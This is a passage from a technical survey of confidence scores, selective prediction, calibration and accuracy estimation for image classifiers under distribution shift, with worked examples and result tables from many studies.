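2. Divide the results by their p-norm, which is (Σⱼ |zⱼ|ᵖ)^(1/p). A large p makes this depend mainly on the largest logits.
3. Use the largest result as the confidence, with p chosen on labelled validation images.

This is how much coverage each network then offers to a user who wants 98% accuracy:

| Network | Confidence | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16-384 | softmax | 61.9% |
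| EfficientNet-V2-XL | softmax | not reached |
| EfficientNet-V2-XL | normalised logit | 55.3% |
| ViT-B/32-SAM | softmax | 36.2% |

The repair reverses the earlier comparison with ViT-B/32-SAM, and EfficientNet-V2-XL is now clearly the better choice for this user.

Cattelan and Silva suspect that such networks give too much probability to classes that have nothing to do with the image. An invented example with 1,000 classes shows how this can spoil the ranking. In one photograph, the predicted class has a logit of 8, a close rival has 6 and the other 998 classes have 1. The softmax confidence is 48.9%. In another, the predicted class also has 8, but there is no close rival and the other 999 classes all have 1.2. This answer looks safer, but its confidence is only 47.3%, because raising the logits of 998 irrelevant classes by 0.2 outweighs removing the rival. At a temperature of 0.5, the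 confidences are 98.1% and 99.9%, so the safer-looking answer ranks higher.

Replacing or retuning the confidence noticeably improved 58 of the 84 ImageNet classifiers that Cattelan and Silva tested. For the other 26, ordinary softmax confidence was already as good as anything they tried. Finding a good p took fewer than 500 labelled images. After these changes, the classifiers' order by area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) was almost the same as their order by accuracy. The apparent conflict between accuracy and good ranking on ImageNet therefore seems to come largely from the confidence formula.

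### Why classifiers fall short of a perfect selector

A perfect selector would accept every right answer before any wrong one. Its accepted answers would be 100% accurate until coverage reached the classifier's accuracy a, and a/c accurate at any higher coverage c. Rabanser and Papernot study how far real classifiers fall below this line, and list five causes:

- **Noise**: some images would be uncertain even for the best possible classifier.
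- **Limited capacity**: the network can't represent the best possible rule, so it makes avoidable errors.
- **Ranking error**: the system accepts answers that are less likely to be right than some it rejects.
- **Sampling**: a finite set of images gives an imprecise threshold and an imprecise accuracy.
- **Imperfect training and changed images**.

The earlier example of a calibrated classifier with 80% accuracy shows the difference between noise and ranking error. The classifier is right on 95% of one half of its answers and 65% of the other half. Suppose that nothing in the images could better predict which answers are right. At 50% coverage, a perfect selector would be 100% accurate, but the best achievable accuracy is 95%, from accepting the first half. No confidence score could remove this 5-point shortfall, which is due to noise. If the system accepted answers at random, its accuracy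 would be 80%, and the additional 15-point shortfall would be ranking error.

Rabanser and Papernot present the causes as an error budget, in which the shortfall can't exceed the sum of the terms, but the printed formula for the capacity term needs correcting for this use. For two classes, it compares the chance that the network's answer is right with the chance that the label is class 1. If the network always answers "class 1" when the label has a 40% chance of being class 1, both chances are 40% and the term is zero, even though "class 0" would be the better answer. The term should compare the network's answer with the best available one. With that correction, noise and avoidable errors already add up to the whole error rate among accepted answers, and ranking matters because it determines which images are accepted. The terms therefore overlap, though the list is still useful for diagnosis.

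The experiments support several of the items. On CIFAR-100 and a dataset of car photographs, larger networks came closer to the perfect selector than a small one did. Accuracy at a given coverage was lower on images whose labels people disagreed about more. Self-adaptive training, which revises the labels of uncertain images during training, reduced the shortfall slightly. Averaging five networks reduced it the most of the methods compared.

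### Setting a threshold that will hold

A threshold that gives 2% errors on one set of images may give more on the next. Trying many thresholds and keeping the best one makes this worse, because the winner may owe its result to luck. Gogulapati shows how to allow for both problems, using the ResNet that was 92.92% accurate on CIFAR-10:

1. Fix a list of candidate thresholds before looking at any labels in the calibration set, which is a separate collection of labelled images.
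2. For each candidate, count the accepted answers in the calibration set and the errors among them.
3. Compute an upper bound on the true error rate, meaning the highest rate that those counts leave plausible.
4. Of the candidates whose bound is below the target, choose the one that accepts the most answers.

The study compared 315 combinations of five scores, 21 candidates for each score, and three calibration set sizes. For the bounds to all hold at once with 95% probability, each can have only a 0.016% chance of failing, which makes them conservative.

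With a target error rate of 5% and 1,000 calibration images, the rule for softmax confidence accepted 845 answers, of which 15 (1.8%) were wrong, with an upper bound of 4.0% on the error rate. On the 10,000 test images, the same threshold accepted 8,480 answers, of which 175 (2.1%) were wrong. Coverage, the share of answers accepted, fell to 80% with 500 calibration images and to 71% with 250.

Small calibration sets reduce coverage because the bound is loose when it is based on few images. At this level of caution, even a rule with no errors must accept at least 171 calibration images before its bound drops below 5%. With only 250 calibration images, the bound can't drop below 5% if a few of the highest-scoring answers are wrong. The guarantee also assumes that future images come from the same source as the calibration images.

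### Entropy, logit margin and other uses of the same outputs

Softmax confidence uses only the largest probability. Entropy, −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ, uses all of them, and the logit margin uses the top two logits. These scores can rank the same two answers differently. Suppose the probabilities are 0.6, 0.4 and 0 for one image, and 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 for another. Softmax confidence is 0.6 for both. Entropy is 0.67 for the first and 0.95 for the second, so it ranks the first as the safer answer. The logit margin is 0.41 for the first and 1.10 for the second, so it ranks the second as safer.

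If the probabilities were exactly right, both answers would have a 60% chance of being correct, and softmax confidence would be the only one of the three scores to give them the same value. Another score can do better only when the probabilities are wrong in a way that it happens to correct.

Cattelan and Silva's results for two networks fit this. They rescaled AURC so that 0 means perfect ranking and 1 means random ranking, whatever the network's accuracy:

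| Score | EfficientNet-V2-XL | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.440 | 0.184 |
| Entropy | 0.597 | 0.197 |
| Logit margin | 0.194 | 0.205 |
| Largest logit | 0.768 | 0.338 |
| Softmax confidence, temperature chosen for AURC | 0.196 | 0.184 |
| Normalised logit | 0.169 | 0.202 |

For VGG16, an older network whose softmax confidence works well, switching to another score doesn't help and sometimes hurts. For EfficientNet-V2-XL, scores based mainly on the largest logits cut the figure by more than half, while entropy makes it worse because it gives the irrelevant classes even more influence.

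On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, Gogulapati found that entropy and softmax confidence performed almost equally, with AUROCs of 92.33% and 92.30%. At 50% coverage, there were eight errors among the accepted answers with either score. The largest logit can still do much worse than softmax confidence when there are few classes. On photographs of scenes in six classes, Kalita and Singh measured AUROCs of 72.2% for the largest logit and 89.2% for softmax confidence.

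### Running the network several times

Monte Carlo dropout keeps dropout on after training and runs each image through the network many times, with different random parts switched off each time. The system can then average the resulting probabilities or measure how much they vary.

Galil and colleagues ran each image 30 times and used the entropy of the result as the score. This consistently lowered AUROC and selective performance compared with the ordinary softmax confidence of the same network. Jaeger and colleagues ran each image 50 times and got better results from dropout. Their benchmark compared it with many other scores, and these are some of the AURCs for convolutional networks on ordinary test images, multiplied by 1,000 (lower is better):

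| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | iWildCam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 5.62 | 70.2 | 62.3 |
| Entropy | 5.59 | 77.0 | 62.7 |
| Largest logit | 6.38 | 87.6 | 90.2 |
| Softmax confidence, averaged over dropout runs | 5.23 | 67.0 | 52.6 |
| Entropy, averaged over dropout runs | 5.43 | 72.4 | 53.5 |
| ConfidNet | 5.32 | 72.7 | 143 |

The two findings on dropout are compatible. Galil and colleagues compared dropout entropy with softmax confidence, and entropy also does worse in every dropout column here. AURC depends on accuracy as well, and Jaeger and colleagues report that dropout made the networks more accurate. Some of dropout's advantage in AURC therefore comes from making fewer errors, which helps users, rather than from detecting errors better.

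ConfidNet, the extra network that predicts the true class probability, beat plain softmax confidence on CIFAR-10, one of the datasets its inventors had used. It did slightly worse than softmax on CIFAR-100 and far worse on iWildCam's wildlife photographs. Jaeger and colleagues found the same pattern with two other methods that need special training, and concluded that none of the published methods beat the softmax baselines, with or without dropout, across a realistic range of conditions. The main exceptions were results on images of classes the network had never seen.

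### Distance from familiar examples

Another kind of score measures how closely an image's features resemble those of training images, without using the probabilities. A widely used version, the Mahalanobis distance, did worse than softmax confidence for the vision transformer in Jaeger and colleagues' benchmark. Its AURC was 21.4 on CIFAR-100, compared with 14.2 for softmax confidence, and 1.48 compared with 0.95 on CIFAR-10 (again multiplied by 1,000).

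Distance could still help when used alongside softmax confidence. Gogulapati tested this by averaging the features of correctly classified images in each class and measuring how far each test image's features were from the average for its predicted class. A logistic regression fitted on 1,000 labelled images then combined this distance with softmax confidence and entropy to estimate the chance of error.

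The combination did worse than confidence alone. Its AUROC was 88.1%, against 92.4% for a regression without the distance, and the difference is far too large to be due to the choice of test images. These are the errors among accepted answers at four levels of coverage:

| Coverage | Softmax confidence | All three signals | Distance alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 | 34 | 48 |
| 70% | 43 | 111 | 157 |
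| 80% | 98 | 171 | 269 |
| 90% | 283 | 286 | 461 |

The combined score does worse almost entirely among the most trusted answers. At 50% coverage it accepts four times as many errors, while at 90% it accepts nearly the same number. The average distance was clearly larger for wrong answers (0.71) than for right ones (0.56), but as with Networks P and Q, a clear difference between averages is a poor guide to how many errors are among the most trusted answers.

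Gogulapati suggests that the regression is partly responsible. Most correct answers have confidences close to 1, where tiny differences still help show which answers are safer to accept. Adding a noisy distance of ordinary size reorders these answers. Including distance in the regression therefore made the ranking worse, although it slightly improved calibration (ECE fell from 2.6% to 1.9%).

### A feature score that does add something

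CANARY is the name that Shin and Kim give to their combined score, described earlier. Unlike Gogulapati's combination, it never did noticeably worse than softmax confidence in their tests on ImageNet. It works in four steps:

1. Remove the 512 directions in which the features of correctly classified training images vary most. Those directions mostly separate the classes, which the confidence already reflects.
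2. In what remains, measure the distance from the new image to its 100th nearest neighbour among correctly classified training images of the predicted class.
3. Convert both the distance and the softmax confidence into percentiles, by comparing them with the values for correctly classified validation images.
4. Add the logarithms of the two percentiles, with a weight chosen to give the highest AUROC on validation images.

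Across five networks and 77 sets of altered or unusual images, CANARY's AUROC equalled or exceeded that of softmax confidence in 379 of 385 comparisons and was at most 0.02 percentage points lower in the rest. This count overstates the strength of the evidence because 75 of the 77 sets contain altered copies of the same ImageNet photographs. The average gains were also small, and were largest for networks whose softmax confidence ranked answers poorly.

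At least three differences could explain the contrast with Gogulapati's result. First, CANARY's distance leaves out the directions that duplicate the confidence, and it uses neighbours instead of one average per class, which better suits classes with several typical appearances. Second, percentiles spread out the crowded high confidences, so noise is less likely to reorder them. Third, the tuned weight on softmax confidence was between 0.70 and 0.95 and could rise towards 1 if the distance were useless, so a method tuned this way should rarely do much worse than confidence alone. Gogulapati's regression was designed to produce accurate probabilities and had no such protection for the ranking.

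Applying CANARY's percentiles and tuned weight to Gogulapati's distance would show how much of the difference in results comes from how the studies combined their scores. If the loss disappeared, the distance itself was not the cause. The two studies also used different kinds of test images, and features may help most on unusual images.

### Agreement under small changes

Kalita and Singh tested whether a classifier's prediction is more likely to be wrong if it changes when the image is altered slightly, for example by rotating it two degrees. They made six altered copies of each image, using rotation, noise, blur, JPEG compression, and changes in brightness and contrast. Their consistency score is the average of the share of copies that get the same answer as the original and one minus the average change in confidence.

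On ordinary images, it detected errors less well than softmax confidence in every family of networks:

| Networks | Softmax confidence | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, last layer retrained | 87.6% | 81.9% |
| Vision transformers, last layer retrained | 89.1% | 85.5% |
| Trained on CIFAR-10 from the start | 92.0% | 90.4% |

Seven runs per image also made it 8 to 15 times slower.

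Kalita and Singh explain the result with an inequality, which the cat photograph from the first section illustrates. Its logits were 5.1 for "car" and 3.2 for "cat", a margin of 1.9. The classifier will change its answer to "cat" on an altered copy only if the fall in the "car" logit and the rise in the "cat" logit add up to at least 1.9. If blurring lowers "car" by 0.5 and raises "cat" by 0.8, the total is only 1.3 and the answer stays the same. Whether an answer flips depends on how far the logits move and on the margin, which can be computed without making any copies.

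So the copies can help only if the logits of wrong answers move farther than those of right answers with the same margin. Kalita and Singh tested this within ten groups of images sorted by margin, and the size of the movement had an AUROC of 51.5%, hardly better than chance. The copies didn't help detect confident errors either: among answers with at least 90% confidence, the share of copies that kept the answer had an AUROC of 50.8%, compared with 77.3% for the logit margin.

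Averaging the softmax outputs over flipped and slightly shifted copies of an image, instead of measuring how much they disagree, raised AUROC from 92.0% to 93.9% for the networks trained on CIFAR-10 but made no difference for another group of 13 networks. Consistency across the copies did better than confidence on some noisy and deliberately manipulated images, where the original logits are misleading.

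Across the three 2026 papers, another signal can improve on softmax confidence if it separates right and wrong answers that have similar logits. Movement under small changes mostly does not separate them on ordinary images. CANARY's leftover features do so slightly, at least on unusual images. A plain distance may also do so, but the harm from combining it badly with softmax confidence can outweigh the benefit of the signal.

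### When a person takes over

The benefit of rejecting answers depends on what happens to the rejected images. With 1,000 calibration images, Gogulapati's threshold rejected 1,520 of the 10,000 test images, and the network was wrong on 533 of those. If a person labelled the rejected images with 95% accuracy, they would make 76 errors. Adding the 175 errors among the accepted answers gives 251, or 2.5% of the test images. The network alone makes 708 errors, and the same person labelling all the images with the same accuracy would make 500.

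Images that are hard for the network may be hard for people too. If the person gets only 80% of the rejected images right, the total is 479 errors, and almost all of the advantage over the person working alone disappears.

In other systems, such as some used for reading medical scans, a person sees every image along with the network's answer and its confidence. These systems have no fixed threshold, so the result depends on how the person reacts to the confidence. Experiments by Tenney and colleagues showed that people don't always react sensibly to other people's confidence. A trial of such a system should count separately how often people follow right and wrong answers, with and without the confidence displayed, since an average over all answers could rise just because people trust the network more.

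Suppose people follow each answer with a probability equal to its displayed confidence. They would then follow a share C1 of the right answers and a share C0 of the wrong ones, where C1 and C0 are the mean confidences on right and wrong answers. The difference between these shares would be the confidence gap. For people who respond this gradually, mean confidence matters more than the tail of the confidence distribution.

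Under this assumption, users would follow 56.5% of ResNet-50's wrong answers and 49.3% of MobileNet-V2's. But ResNet-50 gives fewer wrong answers, so its users would follow a wrong answer on 13.8% of all images, compared with 15.4% for MobileNet-V2. They would follow a right answer on 67.1% of all images, compared with 58.1% for MobileNet-V2.

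## What happens to the gap when the images change

A confidence gap describes a network's answers to one set of images. In use, the network may receive images from a new scanner, or photographs taken at dusk when all the test photographs were taken in daylight. Researchers call this a distribution shift. Accuracy usually falls, C1 and C0 change by different amounts, and some of the new images may not belong to any of the network's classes.

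Suppose a dirty lens affects the images given to the earlier network, which tells cats from dogs by a single number. Cats now average +0.5 instead of +1, and dogs average −0.5 instead of −1, while the spread stays the same. The network still computes its confidence as before.

| | Clean lens | Dirty lens |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 84% | 69% |
| Mean confidence | 84% | 80% |
| C1 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
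| C0 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Gap | 0.16 | 0.08 |

The gap between mean confidence on correct and incorrect answers halves. Accuracy falls by 15 percentage points but mean confidence by less than 5, so a calibrated network becomes overconfident. Mean confidence on incorrect answers (C0) rises because the dogs are now closer to the boundary and more of them land well inside the cats' side.

If the lens instead halved every image's number, and the spread of those numbers with it, no answer would change. Accuracy would stay at 84%, but C1 and C0 would both fall. So we can't say in general whether the averages will rise or fall when the images change.

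### Corrupted photographs

Zhu and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 networks on copies of the test images with 15 kinds of corruption, each at five levels of severity. These are the AUROCs for ordinary cross-entropy training and for their flat-minima method:

| Network | Cross-entropy, clean | Cross-entropy, corrupted | Flat minima, clean | Flat minima, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet110 | 90.8% | 79.5% | 93.8% | 84.7% |
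| WideResNet | 93.2% | 83.8% | 95.4% | 87.3% |
| DenseNet | 92.9% | 82.0% | 94.9% | 84.9% |
| ConvMixer | 92.0% | 81.3% | 94.8% | 84.9% |

Confidence still separates right answers from wrong ones on corrupted images, but much less well than on clean ones. The flat-minima method helped more on corrupted images, and its lead for ResNet110 grew from 3.0 points on clean images to 5.3 on corrupted ones. Even so, for every network, confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well on corrupted images with this method than on clean images with cross-entropy training.

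The drop in separation matters more to a user than it may appear from the AUROCs. With cross-entropy training, a threshold that accepts 95% of ResNet110's right answers also accepts 45% of its wrong answers on clean images and 71% on corrupted ones. The 71% figure assumes a new threshold chosen for the corrupted images, which a user couldn't do without labels for them. The corrupted-image results are also averages over 75 combinations of corruption and severity, so results on the worst combinations were presumably much worse.

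### Images that belong to no class

A classifier has to pick one of its classes even when none of them fits the image. Its answer is then always wrong, so such images affect C0 but not C1.

Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit network averaged 91% confidence on random noise, higher than its 86% on the real digits it got wrong. Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried other unfamiliar images. In the table, AUROC is the probability that an image from the network's own test set gets higher confidence than an unfamiliar one.

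| Network trained on | C0 on its own test set | Unfamiliar images | Mean confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 86% | Random noise | 91% | 90% |
| Digits | 86% | Printed characters | 92% | 85% |
| CIFAR-10 | 80% | Photographs of scenes | 72% | 95% |
| CIFAR-10 | 80% | Random noise | 77% | 97% |
| CIFAR-100 | 66% | Photographs of scenes | 56% | 91% |
| CIFAR-100 | 66% | Random noise | 77% | 88% |

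Confidence on noise was above C0 for two of the networks and below it for the third, so C0 on ordinary test images is a poor guide to confidence on images of no known class. The AUROC is still 90% despite an average confidence of 91%, because most real digits got even higher confidence.

A few such images can dominate C0 when the network is accurate. The digit network made 169 errors on 10,000 test images. Adding 1,000 images of noise would lower its accuracy from 98.3% to 89.4% and raise C0 from 86% to about 90%, because 1,000 of the 1,169 errors would then be on noise.

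Confidence often drops when images are unfamiliar, partly because their features tend to be weak. Pearce and colleagues add that the features tend to occur in unusual combinations, which also usually lowers confidence.

Softmax confidence can fail when an unfamiliar image produces much the same features as a familiar class. Pearce and colleagues found that this overlap caused failures more often than a commonly criticized flaw, which is that confidence approaches 100% for features far beyond anything in the training set. Pretrained networks had less overlap.

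High test accuracy does not ensure that a classifier's confidence will distinguish familiar images from unfamiliar ones. In one experiment, researchers fixed the last-layer weights of a small network in different arrangements, trained the rest on images of three digits, and tested whether confidence could distinguish pictures of clothing from the digits. Test accuracy was about 99.5% with every arrangement, but only evenly spaced weights, or weights that the network was free to learn, gave a high AUROC.

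### Models trained on adversarial images

An adversarial image is one altered slightly to make a network answer wrongly. Adversarial training adds such images to the training set. Grabinski and colleagues collected 71 adversarially trained models and compared them with ordinary models of the same designs. They plotted each model's C1 and C0 on unaltered images and under two attacks, PGD and Squares. Many of the adversarially trained models were trained on images like those PGD produces, but none were trained on images from Squares.

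On unaltered CIFAR-10 images, the ordinary models were highly confident whether they were right or wrong. The adversarially trained models had lower confidence overall and a better balance between C1 and C0. The exceptions were two designs that, with or without adversarial training, had similarly low confidence in their right and wrong answers.

Under PGD, the ordinary models' errors became more confident than their correct answers, so the gap changed sign. The same happened on CIFAR-100. The AUROCs for two designs show how completely the ranking reversed:

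| Design and training | Unaltered | PGD | Squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer ResNet, ordinary | 89.6% | 9.4% | 83.5% |
| 18-layer ResNet, adversarial | 85.2% | 95.9% | 97.3% |
| 28-layer WideResNet, ordinary | 93.3% | 27.8% | 90.8% |
| 28-layer WideResNet, adversarial | 88.5% | 96.4% | 98.2% |

An AUROC of 9.4% means that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen right one more than nine times out of ten, so a confidence threshold would reject the few right answers first. An attack can also leave no right answers, which makes C1 and the gap undefined. Under PGD, an ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.1% to 0.0%.

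On unaltered images, both adversarially trained models in the table ranked their answers slightly worse than the ordinarily trained models did, so their lower confidence on errors is not evidence of better ranking. Some of that lower confidence may result from lower accuracy. This WideResNet was right on 89.7% of CIFAR-10 images after adversarial training, compared with 95.1% after ordinary training.

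The benefit also depends on the kind of change. Under Squares, the ordinary CIFAR models were at least as accurate as the adversarially trained ones, and Grabinski and colleagues suspect that adversarial training fits the particular attacks it includes. They also tested the CIFAR-10 models on corrupted images. The adversarially trained models generally had much lower C0 and tended to rank their answers better than the ordinary ones, but they did worse at ranking when the corruption changed the image's colours or brightness, as with fog, contrast and saturation.

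The paper's figures for expected calibration error (ECE) need more caution. On unaltered CIFAR-10 images, it gives an average of 0.67 for the ordinary models and 0.19 for the adversarially trained ones. Most of the ordinary models are about 95% accurate, and the usual ECE has an upper limit:

ECE ≤ a·(1 − C1) + (1 − a)·C0

The right-hand side is the average distance between an answer's confidence and its correctness (1 or 0). Grouping answers into bins lets overconfidence and underconfidence cancel, so the ECE can be lower than this average but not higher. A network with 95% accuracy could have an ECE of 0.67 only if C1 were 0.35 or less, but these models were highly confident when they were right.

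The paper defines ECE with an exponent p, which is usually 1, but doesn't give the value it used. A very large exponent gives most of the weight to the worst-calibrated answers and could produce a figure like 0.67. Whatever the cause, the paper's ECE values aren't comparable with those in other papers, and C1, C0 and AUROC are better evidence about these models.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

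Someone who runs a classifier often has thousands of new images and no labels for them. They can still compute the mean confidence m. If C1 and C0 had stayed the same as on the old test set, m would reveal the new accuracy, because m = a·C1 + (1 − a)·C0 can be solved for a:

a = (m − C0) / (C1 − C0)

MobileNet-V2 had a C1 of 0.845 and a C0 of 0.493 on ImageNet. If its mean confidence on some new photographs were 0.65, the formula would give an accuracy of (0.65 − 0.493) / 0.352, or 45%. But if C0 had risen to 0.55, the actual accuracy would be (0.65 − 0.55) / 0.295, or 34%.

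A small gap makes the estimate unstable because the formula divides by the gap. An error of 0.01 in m changes the estimate by 0.01/G, which is 2.8 percentage points for MobileNet-V2 and 20 points for a network with a gap of 0.05. The effect of the same error is multiplied by (1 − a) if it is in C0 and by a if it is in C1. If the gap is zero, mean confidence is the same at every accuracy, so the formula can't be used.

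The formula can also give impossible estimates. If MobileNet-V2's mean confidence fell to 0.45, its estimated accuracy would be −12%. The user would then at least know that C1 or C0 had changed.

Two simpler methods estimate accuracy on the new images from mean confidence. The first uses the mean confidence itself as the estimate, which gives 65% for MobileNet-V2. The second, called difference of confidences, subtracts the fall in mean confidence from the accuracy on the old images. MobileNet-V2's mean confidence fell 8.5 points, from 73.5% to 65%, and its old accuracy was 68.7%, so the estimate is 60.2%.

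The formula with fixed averages gives a much lower estimate because it first divides the same 8.5 points by the gap. Difference of confidences assumes that average overconfidence stays the same, while the formula assumes that only the proportions of right and wrong answers change. The unlabelled images don't show which assumption is true.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that no method can reliably estimate a classifier's accuracy from unlabeled images without an assumption about how the images changed. Suppose a new collection has more images of a certain appearance. One class may have become more common, with each class looking the same as before, or that appearance may have become more common, with the chance of each label for a given image unchanged. The images alone are consistent with both explanations,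 but the classifier's accuracy is different in each, so no method can be right for both.

### Counting the confident answers

Garg and colleagues' own method, average thresholded confidence, has two steps:

1. On labelled images from the original source, find a threshold such that the share of answers above it equals the accuracy.
2. On the new images, count the share of answers above that threshold. This is the estimated accuracy.

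The ten-image classifier gets seven answers right, so the threshold must leave seven answers above it, as 0.70 does. One of those seven is wrong (photograph 6), and one right answer (photograph 9) falls below the threshold. The method works on new images as long as these two kinds of mistake keep cancelling out, even if the threshold doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly.

The method for estimating accuracy was tested on many shifted datasets. The table gives its average error in percentage points, after temperature scaling on data from the original source. "Natural" shifts include newly collected photographs, and "synthetic" shifts are image corruptions. Living-17 groups ImageNet's animals into 17 broad classes, and its last row gives the error on kinds of animal that were missing from the training images.

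| Dataset and shift | Mean confidence | Difference of confidences | Thresholded confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, natural | 6.9 | 6.1 | 3.0 |
| CIFAR-10, synthetic | 11.9 | 11.1 | 4.3 |
| ImageNet, natural | 6.0 | 5.8 | 2.2 |
| ImageNet, synthetic | 8.5 | 7.9 | 2.5 |
| Living-17, same kinds of animal | 10.5 | 10.1 | 4.0 |
| Living-17, new kinds of animal | 26.1 | 25.7 | 14.5 |

Thresholded confidence was the best of the three methods in every row, but an average error of 14.5 points is too large for most decisions. Temperature scaling reduced the error of the simplest method, mean confidence, from 18.1 points to 6.0 on ImageNet's natural shifts.

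Garg and colleagues also report that their method overestimates accuracy when the useful feature of the images covers a narrower range than before. The dirty lens has a similar effect because it brings cats and dogs closer together. The threshold from the clean images is a confidence of 0.66, and 77% of the answers to the new images are above it, so the method estimates 77% accuracy when the actual accuracy is 69%. Mean confidence would give 80%. The formula with fixed averages would give about 55%, because C1 fell while C0 rose.

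### Choosing between models without labels

Choosing among several models for the new images only requires ranking them by accuracy. Mean confidence correctly ranks the four ImageNet networks that Wong and colleagues tested, from MobileNet-V1 to ResNet-50, but they used ordinary test photographs.

*What Does Softmax Probability Tell Us about Classifiers Ranking* (Tu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) examined 573 classifiers on shifted images and proposed a measure called softmax correlation. For every pair of classes, the measure multiplies the two softmax probabilities for each image and averages the products over all images. It then compares the resulting table with an ideal one that has the expected share of each class on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A model scores well if it is confident and spreads its answers over the classes in the expected proportions.

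These are rank correlations with the true accuracy on each set of images:

| Images | Accuracy on original test set | Mean confidence | Thresholded confidence | Softmax correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classes, artistic renditions | 0.45 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| ImageNet classes, sketches | 0.51 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| CIFAR-10 with heavy noise | 0.64 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.93 |
| Tissue slides from another source | −0.02 | 0.19 | −0.11 | 0.42 |

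Mean confidence predicts accuracy fairly well on renditions and sketches but is almost useless on noisy CIFAR-10 images. One possible reason is that some networks give nearly all noisy images the same label. A network that labelled every image "frog" with 99% confidence would have a mean confidence of 99% but an accuracy of about 10%. Its softmax correlation score would be lower because it never predicted the other nine classes.

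No measure did well on the tissue slides, where the task was to detect tumours. Tu and colleagues suspect that the models relied on misleading features. The task also has only two classes, so checking how the answers are spread across them reveals less.

### Vision-language models

CLIP and similar models can classify a dataset's images without being trained on that dataset, by comparing each image with a text description of each class. *ViLU* reports that CLIP's own confidence detected errors less well on datasets where CLIP was less accurate. On EuroSAT, a collection of satellite images, CLIP was right 35.8% of the time, and the AUROC for detecting its errors was only 64.1%.

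Some methods adjust such a model to the new images while it is in use. *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty* (2026) measured how this affects calibration on four shifted versions of ImageNet. Unadjusted CLIP had an average accuracy of 57.2% and an ECE of 5.0%. One adjustment method, TPS, raised accuracy to 63.2% but also raised the ECE to 28.5%. If nearly all of that error was overconfidence, mean confidence was around 92%. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE to 14.1%, still almost three times that of unadjusted CLIP.

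Temperature scaling also failed to help in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026), which compared two models' stated and internal confidence on degraded images. The paper attributes this to the fact that rescaling can't add information about errors that isn't already there.

A shift in the images may also make signals other than softmax confidence less reliable. *Dynamic Distribution-Aware Uncertainty Tracking in Vision-Language Representation Learning* (2026) found that CLIP could keep or improve its accuracy on shifted images while ViLU's trained uncertainty estimates got substantially worse. By contrast, Shin and Kim's combined score had its largest advantage over softmax confidence under natural shifts.

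### Medical images from another hospital

Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, trained two networks on chest X-rays released by Stanford and tested them on X-rays from another hospital system. The networks looked for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) and pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), with a separate yes-or-no answer for each. Zhang and colleagues fitted temperatures on 202 X-rays from the original source and kept them for the new hospital:

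| Network and finding | C0 before | C0 after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, pneumothorax | 0.833 | 0.864 | 0.022 | 0.028 |
| ResNet-50, pleural effusion | 0.721 | 0.764 | 0.181 | 0.181 |
| DenseNet-121, pneumothorax | 0.791 | 0.819 | 0.049 | 0.046 |
| DenseNet-121, pleural effusion | 0.702 | 0.741 | 0.100 | 0.105 |

Temperature scaling barely changed the ECE and raised C0 in all four cases, which Zhang and colleagues consider a safety problem. The rise was inevitable because the networks were underconfident on the original X-rays. The fitted temperatures were therefore between 0.75 and 0.82, and a temperature below 1 raises every confidence. C1 must have risen as well, and because there were only two possible answers, the ranking of predictions by confidence stayed the same. The danger is for a user who keeps a fixed threshold such as 0.9, because more errors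 will now pass it. The table also gives another reason not to judge calibration by C0, since the same network and finding had both the highest C0 and the lowest ECE.

Some of the confident errors seem to come from a misleading feature. Zhang and colleagues made heat maps of the areas that most influenced the DenseNet's answers. The map centred on the upper right lung in 15 of the 18 cases of pneumothorax that the DenseNet identified with high confidence, and in all eight of its confident false alarms. The ResNet used more varied areas and gave four confident false alarms. With so few cases, this evidence is only suggestive.

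Medical image collections often have a few common classes and many rare ones, which makes accuracy harder to estimate. In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) point out that a single temperature can match overall confidence to accuracy while leaving the model overconfident on common classes and underconfident on rare ones. They therefore fitted a separate temperature or threshold for each predicted class.

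The tests used skin-lesion photographs from seven outside collections and corrupted, unbalanced versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Separate thresholds reduced the average error of thresholded confidence from 4.4 to 3.5 percentage points, and averaging several methods reduced it to 3.1.

Li and colleagues expect their method to work when a scanner or site changes but the relation between confidence and correctness stays roughly the same. For more severe changes, they recommend labelling a small sample of the new images. Even 100 random images would give the accuracy with a standard error of at most 5 percentage points. C0 would be estimated from only the wrong answers. If there were 30 of these and their confidences had a standard deviation of 0.25, its standard error would be about 0.046.
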